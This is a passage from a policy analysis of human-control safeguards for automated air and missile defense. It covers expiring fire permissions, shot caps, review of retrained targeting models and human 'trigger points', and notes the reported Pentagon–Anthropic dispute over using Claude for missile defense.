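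Another safeguard is to have permission to fire expire after a set time. Just Security discusses a drone swarm sent against a particular group of tanks that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers a search for individual tanks. An air defense firing rule can similarly become outdated when friendly aircraft return. A time limit exposes fewer friendly flights to a faulty rule, but it helps less if friendly jets fly mostly during raids.

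An expiry time also means that somebody has to decide to continue automatic fire, so it doesn't become permanent through neglect. Permission could run out in the middle of an attack, so the network should warn officers beforehand and go back to requiring human consent to fire if nobody renews it. A battery that has lost contact is a harder case because headquarters can't renew its permission. A short extension that covers only missiles aimed at the battery itself would preserve self-defense without letting an isolated battery keep defending a region automatically.

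These limits work best together. For a regional defense against ballistic missiles, officers could allow automatic fire against confirmed missiles for an hour at a time, with a cap on shots and with priorities that an accountable official had approved. Aircraft, doubtful tracks and launches over another country would still need a person's decision. Launches over another country would often have to be abandoned, because three minutes may be too short for anyone with the necessary authority to act. Unless a war has already begun, losing those interceptions is better than risking a mistake that could start one.

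Michael has said that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk, which sounds partly similar. Yet he objected when Anthropic offered case-by-case exceptions to its restrictions, because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. That is a reasonable complaint about a supplier's contract, but permission to fire is different because commanders can revise it whenever a new weapon or threat appears.

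Amoroso and Tamburrini want governments to make strict human control the default and agree internationally on each exception. That won't happen soon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that UN talks among 128 countries ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The talks will continue until 2028, and in the meantime each government can set its own limits.

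### AI models that identify or assign targets

Michael wants AI to do more than speed up the existing steps. In an interview with Pirate Wires, he suggested that it could distinguish decoys from missiles and choose a weapon based on the target's path. The argument for theater-wide fire depends partly on these two decisions, since a wrong identification can kill friendly crews and a bad weapon assignment can leave people undefended.

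Michael's dispute with Anthropic was partly about missile defense. A defense official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when the Pentagon asked whether it could use the company's Claude model to help stop an intercontinental missile, chief executive Dario Amodei replied, in effect, that officials could call and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. Michael himself said the company had offered an exception for the hypersonic scenario.

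The two sides were therefore closer on missile defense than they appeared in public. Anthropic still held that the leading AI systems of early 2026 were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That view was consistent with letting a model help analysts recognize a launch, as long as the model didn't also decide whether to fire.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that learned decision-making calls for more human control because it can make a weapon's behavior less predictable. They cite tests in which slightly altered inputs caused learned systems to make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. An enemy designing decoys has good reason to look for such inputs.

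Learned models also need retraining when conditions change, such as when an enemy introduces a drone that looks different on radar. CSIS argues that a full senior review after every retraining could become an impossible barrier. It suggests that reviewers approve the methods for collecting training data and testing updates, and specify which changes would require another review. This is practical for a war in which targets change from month to month, but a network could spread a bad update to every launcher within hours. Engineers could install each update on a few batteries first, with consent required for every shot, and compare the results.

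Lozano's plan for IBCS begins with a list of what human operators do at each terminal. Engineers would then write software to make some of the operators' decisions, with "trigger points" at which it must return the decision to a person. If the trigger depends only on the model's confidence, the software could fire on a friendly drone, because a model that was not trained on that drone may still classify it as a missile with 99 percent confidence. The same track would go to an operator if the trigger were based on outside facts, such as an overdue friendly flight in that sector.
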